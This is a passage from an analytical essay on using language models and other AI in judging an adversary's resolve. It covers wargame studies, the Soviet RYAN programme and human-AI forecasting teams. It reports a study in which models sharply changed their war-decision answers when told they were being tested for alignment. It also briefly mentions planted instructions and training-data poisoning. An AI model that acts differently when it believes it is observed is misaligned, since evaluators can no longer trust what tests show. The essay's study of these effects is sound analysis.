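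The other study, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 versions of the decision varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the time, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

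The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths came first for 12. If a simulated leader gives less weight to winning and to support at home, the model is no longer playing the same leader, even if the change looks like an improvement. Chupilkin tested an unusually direct sentence, so the study does not show how models respond to subtler signs of a test. A crisis between invented countries called Alpha and Beta may well be such a sign.

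Even technical settings can affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day game in which a small model played eight countries. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut average escalation by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut it by 57 per cent. They present this as good news, because users can restrain a model that advises them. But someone using a model to simulate Corvia can't work out which temperature to use from what is known about Corvia.

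The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise the only nuclear-armed side after nine rounds of escalation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

### Why a count of moves is not a probability

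If the simulated Corvia backs down in 70 of 100 games, the usual statistical margin puts the model's true rate between about 61 and 79 per cent. If the staff play 10,000 games and it backs down in 7,000, the range narrows to between 69 and 71 per cent. The staff then know very precisely how often this model backs down with these instructions at this temperature. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because repetition reduces random error but does not remove any bias in how the model plays Corvia.

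The 70 games are evidence of a bluff only if they would be more probable with the real Corvia bluffing than with it resolved. But the staff don't know how resolved the real Corvia is, and the model has no information about it either, so the same instructions would produce about the same 70 games in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the staff should not change their estimate. The games could justify a change only if the model had a record of playing other governments whose later behaviour matched its moves, and hardly any such record exists.

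A simulation can also make an old opinion look like new evidence. If the staff already think Corvia is bluffing, they may describe its president as cautious and its exporters as powerful. The simulated Corvia then backs down, and the result looks like independent support for their view, even though it came from their own assumptions.

Analysts can still use the games to decide which facts to look for. If, in several games, Corvia responds to escorts by arresting the island's fishermen, the analysts can ask whether it has ever done so in reality and what preparations they would see first. They can then weigh any evidence they find as they would any other evidence.

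### Good uses for a simulated adversary

The safest use is to collect moves the staff haven't considered. A move that appears in one game out of 100 may deserve as much attention as one that appears in 50. In the Taiwan game, GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda that the human committee had missed. Its members said afterwards that they would have considered such ideas and would often have adopted them. Someone has to check each suggestion against the facts, as the offer of gas to Poland shows.

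A staff can also use the games to find out which assumptions their plan depends on. They might write four versions of Corvia, each combining a limited or ambitious aim with a low or high tolerance of loss, and test the escort plan against each version using several models. If the plan fails only against the ambitious versions, the staff know they need better evidence of Corvia's aims. If it fails against all four, the plan may have a fault unrelated to Corvia. In either case, an analyst should be able to defend the conclusion without citing the game.

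Panda and Reddie favour keeping people in the adversary's seat and giving them a model as an assistant. The model can suggest responses that a human player might overlook, draft the news and intelligence reports that advance the game, and search the transcripts afterwards for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions. This takes less advantage of the technology's speed, but it preserves the human reasoning that the game is supposed to bring out.

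Perhaps the most valuable use is practice. The organisers could secretly decide whether the simulated Corvia is resolved or bluffing, write the instructions accordingly, and check in trial games that the two versions behave differently. The staff would play without knowing which version they faced, and write down each turn how likely they think it is that Corvia is resolved. At the end they would learn the answer and could calculate their Brier scores. Real crises almost never provide that feedback. The organisers should change the model from time to time, or the staff may only learn to recognise how one model plays a bluff.

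## Deception, missing evidence and fixed assumptions

Unlike the Corvia in a practice game, the real Corvia has reason to hide its ships or forge a document. It may also work out what the staff believes and act in ways that seem to confirm it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. But he thinks problems like these will persist however much AI improves, and argues that it won't eliminate strategic surprise.

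Brenner (2026) makes the same case in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, with examples from past crises. Governments may lack the data that matter, or have data that an adversary planted. Precedent may mislead them, and leaders may refuse to believe good evidence. Adversaries also change course in response to what others predict and do.

### Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973

Brenner writes that the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days in the autumn of 1962 because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

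The lack of photographs should not have changed the analysts' estimate of whether Cuba had missiles. With no aircraft overhead, they would have had no pictures of missiles whether or not the missiles were there, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Clear photographs of every likely site that showed no missiles would have been strong evidence that there were none. A language model can distinguish these cases if it has the flight records. If it has only the finished reports, it may treat repeated statements of "no evidence of missiles" as evidence that there were none.

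The reliance on precedent is harder to fix. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected missiles that August because he thought Moscow would hardly send advanced air defences to Cuba unless it had something valuable to protect there. A current language model could easily suggest the same idea, but it would probably also suggest several innocent explanations, and someone would still have to choose between them. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the mistaken estimate, later argued that his analysts were wrong because they had not expected Nikita Khrushchev to make such a blunder. French intelligence misread Putin in much the same way. A better model could help analysts imagine a leader's mistakes, but it could predict one only with evidence of the leader's false beliefs.

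Israel had plenty of evidence in 1973, but Eli Zeira, the head of its military intelligence, was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal. His certainty rested on a belief that Israeli officers called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. The Concept came from good intelligence about Egyptian thinking, but President Anwar Sadat dropped the condition in late 1972 and planned a limited crossing. Egypt had held many real exercises before, and it disguised its build-up as another one.

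Those exercises might have fooled software as well as people. A system trained on a year of troop movements would learn that build-ups beside the canal normally end with the troops going home. Analysts could instead have used a language model to list, every morning, what Israel would expect to see if the Concept were out of date. Zeira could have ignored the list. Brenner is right that AI can't persuade someone whose mind is closed, and gives as a recent example President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. But a government can decide who receives the model's output. If the list had gone to the prime minister as well, Zeira's closed mind would have mattered less.

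Better models would therefore help most where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together, or where analysts have not thought of a possibility. They would help much less where an adversary such as North Korea keeps the evidence secret. Brenner also lists classification rules and legal limits, which governments can change without any advance in AI.

The adversary's reactions look like the most lasting obstacle. Brenner points out that governments adjust to one another's moves, unlike the rain, which doesn't stop because someone carries an umbrella. He also cites a paradox named after the intelligence scholar Michael Handel: the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. In 1941, high-ranking American officers refused to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Software can list improbable attacks, but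 an attacker with similar software can find out which ones the defender probably ranks last.

Brenner goes too far in calling the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". Human and machine forecasters now give useful probabilities for political events weeks or months ahead. Brenner mainly objects to AI that replaces human judgement, which leaves plenty of room for AI that informs it.

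### RYAN, a machine for detecting intent

The Soviet Union used a computer and a worldwide watch list to try to detect an enemy's intent to attack. The programme is usually called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it to the agency's officers in 1981. In speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation in Washington, he made it the main objective of Soviet intelligence "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy".

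The fullest public account of the computer is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990). The board reported that the KGB developed a model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, reportedly the kinds of factor that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy.

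The model set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 but wanted a score of 70 to provide a margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The KGB's model calculated how close the United States was to decisive superiority, but it did not measure what Washington intended. The analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it had that superiority. Adding items to the model could make the measure of power more precise, but it could not test this assumption. Berrier made a similar assumption in 2022 when he inferred Ukraine's will to fight from its readiness. The Board suspected that a numerical answer appealed to the Soviet leaders because nearly all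 of them had trained as engineers.

RYAN's other half was a list of warning signs for intelligence officers abroad to watch for. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is much longer and includes former presidents arriving in Washington, officials leaving dinners early, an unusually full car park at the White House, and instructions to the National Archives to protect important documents.

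Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, put the total at 292 indicators. East German intelligence reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. Jones finds the full list more rational than its reputation suggests, since it also covered missile bases, communications and the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war. But Fischer considers the approach out of date for the nuclear age, because a third of American strategic forces were on permanent alert and could attack without weeks of visible preparation. He suggests that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

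Even sensible indicators produce false alarms when there are 226 of them. If each had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, independently of the others, four or five would appear in a typical fortnight, and only about one fortnight in a hundred would have none. Officials have ordinary reasons to work late or leave a dinner early, such as a budget deadline or a sick child. To interpret a full car park, the KGB needed to know how often it was full when nobody was planning a war.

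The East German files show no sign that either service solved this. Fischer found no ranking of the indicators, no numerical weights and no threshold at which they would add up to an attack. This seems to conflict with the Board's account of 40,000 weighted items. The most likely explanation is that the Board was describing RYAN's computer, which scored the balance of power, and Fischer was describing its watch list, which officers interpreted by hand. It is not certain who owned the computer, because Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said a similar model belonged to the defence ministry.

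### How the reports confirmed the premise

KGB headquarters told its officers what it expected to find before they began looking. The February instructions described the likely course of a Western attack and required a report every two weeks, even when there was nothing new. Gordievsky called the result a vicious circle, in which officers had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it, and headquarters became alarmed and asked for more.

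The Board's account of the London station supports this. None of the officers there who covered politics for RYAN believed an attack was near, and two complained that Moscow had misunderstood the Americans. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand.

Pressure of this kind removes most of the information from a report. Suppose Moscow put the probability that the West was preparing to attack at 5 per cent. If London would send an alarming report 95 per cent of the time before an attack and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, one report would raise the estimate to 33 per cent. But if pressure to please headquarters led London to send one 75 per cent of the time in peace, the estimate should rise only to about 6 per cent. An analyst in Moscow, or a computer, would see the same report in both cases, and someone would need to know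 how headquarters had worded its request to tell them apart.

American agencies may also have added to Soviet fears. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that, according to the FBI, agencies running double agents had sometimes given them material that Moscow could read as a sign of plans for a first strike. Double-agent operations had also revealed that Warsaw Pact services were changing what they looked for, but American agencies did not link this to the list of key indicators in their own warning system.

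A modern staff could quickly recreate this circle with a language model. If they ask it for "signs that Corvia is preparing a blockade", it will list some, and they may quote that list as background in their next request. They would be safer asking what has changed in Corvia's behaviour, in either direction, and having a second analyst ask for signs that Corvia is looking for a way out. RYAN also shows how hard it is to stop such a routine once it has staff and deadlines. Its monthly reports continued until April 1989, though one on the signs of a sudden nuclear attack described NATO eliminating nuclear missiles.

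### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The exercise matched several of the KGB's indicators of war. About 16,000 American troops flew to Europe in the wider series of exercises, and headquarters staff wore protective suits and practised a new format for nuclear messages. The KGB had also warned its officers that an attack might be disguised as an exercise. But NATO held Able Archer every year, so most of these signs were poor evidence of war, even though the 1983 version had some new features.

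Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were and what part RYAN played. The Board concluded that key leaders genuinely believed the United States was seeking superiority that might lead to a sudden strike, and that Washington may have put relations "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also thought genuine fear was a better explanation than propaganda. The National Security Archive shares that view but has found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

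Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYAN was a young research project, "nowhere near operational" at the time, and that Soviet leaders never considered striking first. Some of the disagreement is over how to read the same evidence. In 1981 Andropov told the head of East German state security that Washington was preparing for war but was "not willing to start" one. The National Security Archive presents the remark as ominous, while Miles takes it as a sign that Andropov thought Washington understood the risks.

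The records that would settle RYAN's role are missing. Historians have no RYAN report from November 1983, and East Germany did not begin collecting for the programme in earnest until 1985. The Board believed that the Politburo received the computer's results every month, but it could not tell how far those results shaped decisions and found no link to military plans. The leaders' fear seems more likely to have produced RYAN than to have resulted from it, although the reports could then have kept the fear alive. Miles's argument weakens the story of a near-disaster much more than the evidence of bad collection, which comes from the KGB's own instructions and the officers who carried them out.

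Washington had fixed assumptions as well. In December 1983 the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to the National Security Archive. Two national estimates in 1984 were just as firm. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later recalled that Reagan had seen Gordievsky's reporting as part of a Soviet campaign against new American missiles (War on the Rocks, 2021). The Board objected that analysts had defended one strong conclusion by explaining away facts that did not fit.

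It recommended giving each serious explanation two weights, one for how probable it is and one for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put an 85 per cent chance on propaganda and 15 per cent on real fear. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda, real fear should have had more influence on how NATO ran its exercises, even though it was less likely. The allied staff could do the same with Corvia and use a language model to write the best case for each explanation before anyone chooses between them.

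### Evidence an adversary can shape

The KGB mostly deceived itself, but a rival can also deceive a system on purpose if it knows roughly how the system works. The history of commercial AI is a poor guide to this danger because, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out, AI companies operate under the rule of law and war is anarchic. Suppliers who falsify a shop's data might be taken to court, but Corvia's navy would not face a court for feeding false data to an adversary's system.

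The rival can interfere at several points. It can build decoys for cameras, transmit false ship positions, or flood the internet with statements that a language model will later summarise. It can hide instructions to the model inside an ordinary-looking document. It can also try to put false examples into training data, which the Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* calls data poisoning. Egypt needed no access to Israeli systems in 1973, because the exercises it held taught Israel to see such exercises as harmless.

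The staff can estimate how much such interference matters. The tanker detour was strong evidence of resolve only if it really happened. Suppose the staff relies on the positions that ships broadcast, which Corvia can falsify. The table starts from a 30 per cent chance that Corvia is resolved and leaves out the mobilisation. As before, the chance that Corvia really diverts its tankers is 60 per cent if it is resolved and 10 per cent if it is bluffing.

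| Chance that Corvia fakes the detour if it doesn't make it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Corvia is resolved after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 72% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 38% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 32% |

When faking is easy and likely, a dramatic report should move the estimate by about two points. In the table, both kinds of Corvia are equally willing to fake. If only a bluffing Corvia faked reports, and did so 80 per cent of the time, the report would be evidence of a bluff and the estimate would fall to 24 per cent.

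AI makes the problem worse by making text, images and video easier to produce. Footage of sailors loading mines, for example, can now be made without sailors or mines. But AI does little to make it easier or less expensive to send tankers the long way round. The staff can therefore recover much of the lost information by checking for consequences that Corvia would find hard to stage, such as whether cargoes reached foreign buyers late or radar satellites detected ships on the longer route. An analyst should write "How hard would it be for Corvia to fake this?" beside each important item before a model adds it to the estimate.

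The staff can also be too suspicious. If it dismisses everything that Corvia could conceivably have staged, it will also dismiss true warnings, as Zeira did. Estimating a rough probability that a report was faked lets the staff give it less weight without ignoring it.

### When several tools agree

A staff that distrusts one model may consult three, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right 80 per cent of the time, whether an adversary is resolved or bluffing, and all three conclude that Corvia is resolved. If their errors are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and a prior estimate of 30 per cent that Corvia is resolved rises to 96 per cent. If the models always err together, the second and third add no evidence, so the ratio remains 4 and the estimate rises only to 63 per cent.

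Even a little overlap between the three tools makes a unanimous answer much less reliable. If they work independently, the chance that the unanimous answer is wrong is about 4 per cent. If they give one shared answer in a tenth of cases and work independently in the rest, that chance rises to 11 per cent. If they share an answer in half of cases, it rises to 27 per cent.

Different language models are prone to making the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods, and some products with different names run on the same underlying model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The day before the strikes on Iran, five models from five developers all predicted a fairly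 quick diplomatic settlement. Their predictions also drew on the same news, so one well-placed false report could have distorted all five.

Brenner expects competing AI systems to disagree most of the time, and warns that if they ever reached a consensus inside a government, surprise would become more likely. That seems too strong as a general rule, because systems may agree when the evidence is clear. The danger is that officials stop looking once the systems agree. Agreement is worth more when it comes from sources that use different evidence, such as ship-tracking software and an analyst reading intercepted messages. Staff can also test a group of language models by removing the most important report and asking again. If all the models change their answer, they were relying on the same report and their agreement should count as one source.

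### A rival with its own AI

Corvia will probably have AI too, and the staff may know little about it. *Algorithmic Stability* describes games that CSIS, a research centre in Washington, ran in early 2023 to test how much that matters. In the games, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised an invented nuclear power, Green. Its nuclear rival, Purple, was in a dispute with one of Green's allies. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis would escalate over three rounds.

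The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups. Both groups knew that Purple used AI, but only one received an intelligence estimate of how capable the AI was. In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups chose similar mixes, and there was no significant difference in the average severity of their choices or in their estimates of nuclear risk in the later rounds.

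The two groups did choose different moves. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to notice it. Players who didn't know preferred moderate moves that would test Purple's capabilities and resolve. These made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group. The uninformed group also responded more aggressively to Purple's large conventional strikes in the third round, a statistically significant difference.

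The last result is weak evidence for the plausible idea that people who can't tell how a rival reads signals will send stronger ones. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and if knowledge of the AI made no difference, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about one in four. With 29 players, the games could also have missed real differences of moderate size. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the games cannot show this because both groups faced a rival that had AI. CSIS acknowledges the need for games in which the rival has no AI, and for more players from outside the United States.

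The players' reasoning may be more useful than the counts. They wanted more surveillance aircraft near Purple, but worried that its software would wrongly classify the flights as preparations to attack. In the informed group, some wanted to confuse the AI that advised Purple's leaders. In the uninformed group, some feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its bad algorithms with old data and make the algorithms' advice worse. A government that wants Corvia to read its restraint correctly has a reason to leave Corvia's systems working. It should also check how its own exercises would register in a system like RYAN, as the Board advised in 1990.

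### Threats that a computer would carry out

A state could also use automation to look more resolved. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from the difficulty of making a nuclear threat believable when the target can retaliate. A leader who has handed the decision to a computer is more firmly committed than one who makes a speech, because fear of a suicidal outcome would not stop the computer from launching.

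The test used an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system launches the weapon automatically when Russian sensors detect the NATO action. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

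| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing Putin's line |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, 2024, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 British members of parliament, 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower with automation |

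The politicians gave the most relevant answers here, and the oddest. They did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down from such an unusual threat. Each politician read both versions, which could have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Members of parliament are also not nuclear specialists, and they answered the survey without staff or secret intelligence.

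The scenario removes what would be the hardest problem in a real crisis, which is telling whether a claim of automated launch is true. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) observe that a state would be very unlikely to show anyone its launch software and would have every reason to pretend the system was on. A bare claim of automation is therefore as easy to make as any other boast. They argue that the claim might still work if the target thought there was a reasonable chance it was true. A threat can therefore succeed without being good evidence of the leader's resolve.

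### What an automated act reveals

Suppose a Corvian patrol boat fires warning shots at a merchant ship, and the staff had put the chance that Corvia is resolved at 30 per cent. If a Corvian admiral weighed the risks and gave the order, the staff might think the shots 60 per cent likely from a resolved Corvia and 20 per cent likely from a bluffing one. The estimate would then rise to 56 per cent. But if software fires whenever a ship crosses a line on the map, the shots might be 90 per cent likely whether Corvia is resolved or bluffing. The staff would then learn only that a ship crossed the line, and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If the staff had thought, before the shots, that an admiral and software were equally likely to control the firing, the estimate should rise to about 37 per cent.

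With an automated system, the evidence of resolve comes mostly from the earlier decision to switch it on. That decision is a strong signal of resolve if Corvia's leaders accepted a real risk of a clash they could not stop. The signal is much weaker if an officer can override the software at any moment, or if the leaders did not understand what it would do. The Soviet system Dead Hand was only partly automatic. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker.

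A recommendation is harder to interpret than a trigger. If Corvia's president orders escorts to turn back because an AI system advised it, the order still shows that the president accepted the risk. But the president may have accepted it only because the system estimated the danger at 5 per cent, and may retreat on learning that the estimate was wrong. The staff could mistake the president's confidence in a forecast for willingness to suffer.

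What Corvia's leaders do next is better evidence, because a human has to choose it. They might apologise, switch the system off or send more boats. In Payne's games, the side that had an accident never told its opponent, and the opponent took the move as deliberate. The allied government could avoid repeating that by asking Corvia privately whether it had meant to fire. Corvia might lie, but if it was bluffing and wanted to back down, the question would give it a chance to do so.

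## Combining human and machine judgement

Suppose the allied staff put the chance that Corvia would hold out against escorts at 44 per cent, and a language model given the same file estimates 71 per cent. The government needs one estimate. The staff could keep their own figure, adopt the model's, average the two, or read the model's reasons and reconsider. Most experiments on people working with AI have tested the last option, with disappointing results.

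Researchers judge human-machine teams by whether they achieve augmentation, which means doing better than the humans alone, or complementarity, which means doing better than both the humans alone and the machine alone. If the staff would be right in 70 per cent of cases, the model in 80 per cent and the two together in 75 per cent, the team achieves augmentation but not complementarity. A government that will never let a machine judge an adversary's intent and resolve on its own may settle for augmentation. It should still care about the five-point gap between the team and the model, because the same people and model might close it by working together differently.

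### Teams and their better half

The standard baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

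| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of humans or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creative tasks | +0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, where humans were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, teams thus did better than humans alone but did not outperform the better of the two partners, human or machine, working alone. Teams' losses were clearer on decision tasks, and judging whether Corvia is resolved or bluffing is one. Outperforming the better partner is a demanding standard, though, because researchers learn which partner was better only after scoring both, while a staff in a crisis has to choose beforehand.

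The last two rows of the table matter most. They come from one set of experiments with two tasks, in which people from the same pool used the same screen and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. A human made the final choice after seeing the AI's output in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, so this skill largely determined the result.

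It is hard to say which of those two cases describes Corvia. The machine may well be better than the officer at short-term political questions, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute for the view that it already is. Neither has a track record of judging resolve, and an experienced officer may feel more accurate than the machine while being less accurate.

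Teams of humans and generative AI still tend to do worse than the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, teams beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of the better of the human and the AI. The results vary a great deal between experiments, and humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. But the new set of studies hardly overlaps with the old one, so the agreement between the two is meaningful.

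In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes this to people who drew information out of the model and checked it for errors, rather than accepting whatever it produced.

### Learning when to overrule the machine

People can learn that skill only if they find out when the machine was wrong, and most experiments did not give them that feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 baseline. They found, in work first posted in December 2025, that a typical participant completed one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no correct answers afterwards. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the outcome.

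Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI gave explanations. Teams that received explanations without feedback scored 0.31 below the better partner, while teams that received both scored 0.30 above. Explanations can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback can help people learn which explanations tend to accompany right answers. However, only 24 results came from conditions with both, and their plausible range is −0.18 to +0.48. No experiment in the set compared participants with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

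The staff would struggle to get such feedback on Corvia. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning, and feedback on resolve is often both. The smaller questions suggested earlier would provide feedback sooner, but learning when to trust the model about tankers may not teach an officer when to trust it about a president's tolerance of losses.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

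The American intelligence community tested human-machine teams on forecasting world events before language models were useful for the purpose. Its research agency, IARPA, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, whose main trial lasted from April to November 2019. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that took part. It covered 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, elections and oil prices, and 1,085 people recruited online made the forecasts.

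About half of the participants formed a control group with no charts and no machine forecasts. The organisers randomly divided the rest into three groups. The first saw historical data, the second also saw a statistical model's forecast, and the third could adjust the model themselves. The models mostly projected past figures forward, and their forecasts were available for 177 of the questions.

The best hybrid method had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best method using the control group alone, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* summary reports this as a gain of about 10 per cent. The gain is weaker evidence for the value of machines than it seems, because the winning method also used the control group's forecasts and so drew on twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues attributed about 97 per cent of the gain to a better way of pooling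 all the human forecasts, and the rest to adding the machine's forecasts directly. Some of the people had already seen the machine's forecasts, so its full contribution was probably larger, but none of the separate effects was statistically significant.

Seeing the model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, which fits the pattern in the bird and hotel review examples. People rarely used the controls that let them adjust the model. A half-hour course on probability and on when to trust the models improved accuracy.

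The machine's forecasts also became more valuable when fewer people answered a question. In simulations that removed forecasters at random, accuracy fell less when the machine's forecasts were included. A crisis staff may have only three or four people who know Corvia well, so this result may matter more to it than the overall gain. The winning method gave each machine forecast the weight of eight average people on questions with a clear data series, and the weight of four on other questions.

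### Three ways of using a language model

A pilot study of language models found an even wider gap between users. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. They forecast events that people were betting real money on at Polymarket, a prediction market. Only some teams had a language model, and each person entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people who had used a model into three working styles.

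| Forecaster | People | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The market's own price | | 3.5 |

Lower scores are better, and someone who knew nothing could score 25 by answering 50 per cent every time. The nine people who checked their guesses did worse than that. Together, the 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6, barely better than the people without one and far worse than the models. A manager who looked only at that average would conclude that the software made little difference.

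The results don't show that the nine best forecasters succeeded because of their style. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's point of view, and people with these traits might both question a model well and forecast well. Because participants worked in threes, the nine could come from as few as three teams. The 24 who adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 7.1, so either their questions were harder or they didn't copy the answer faithfully. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

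A staff that writes its own assessment before consulting the model should still be worried by the result for people who used it to check a guess. Ming's notes suggest that these people used the model to strengthen their opinion rather than to challenge it. Recording an estimate first is still sensible, because the staff can later see how much the model changed it. But the staff should then ask the model for the best case against the estimate instead of asking it to confirm the estimate.

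Ming also tried a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. The share of users who reasoned back and forth rose from 21 to 30 per cent, while those who would have copied an answer fell back to the level of people working without AI. Almost everyone rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10, and senior strategists under time pressure would probably be even less satisfied.

Other evidence on advice is mixed. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites another in which a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision without necessarily improving their predictions, particularly when time was short.

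### A second human breaks the tie

If people are poor at deciding when to trust the machine, a fixed rule can decide for them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple one. A person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working independently, decides. Every final answer therefore has the support of at least one person.

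The rule works like a majority vote among two humans and a machine, except that the second human often isn't needed. The calculation assumes that each human is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if both humans would be right, which has probability h², or if only one of them would be and the machine is right, which has probability 2h(1 − h)m. With humans at 70 per cent and a machine at 75 per cent, the total is 0.49 + 0.315, or 80.5 per cent. A majority vote among three humans would reach 78.4 per cent.

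| Machine alone | Confirmation tree, humans at 70% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 74.2% |
| 75% | 80.5% |
| 85% | 84.7% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 91.0% |

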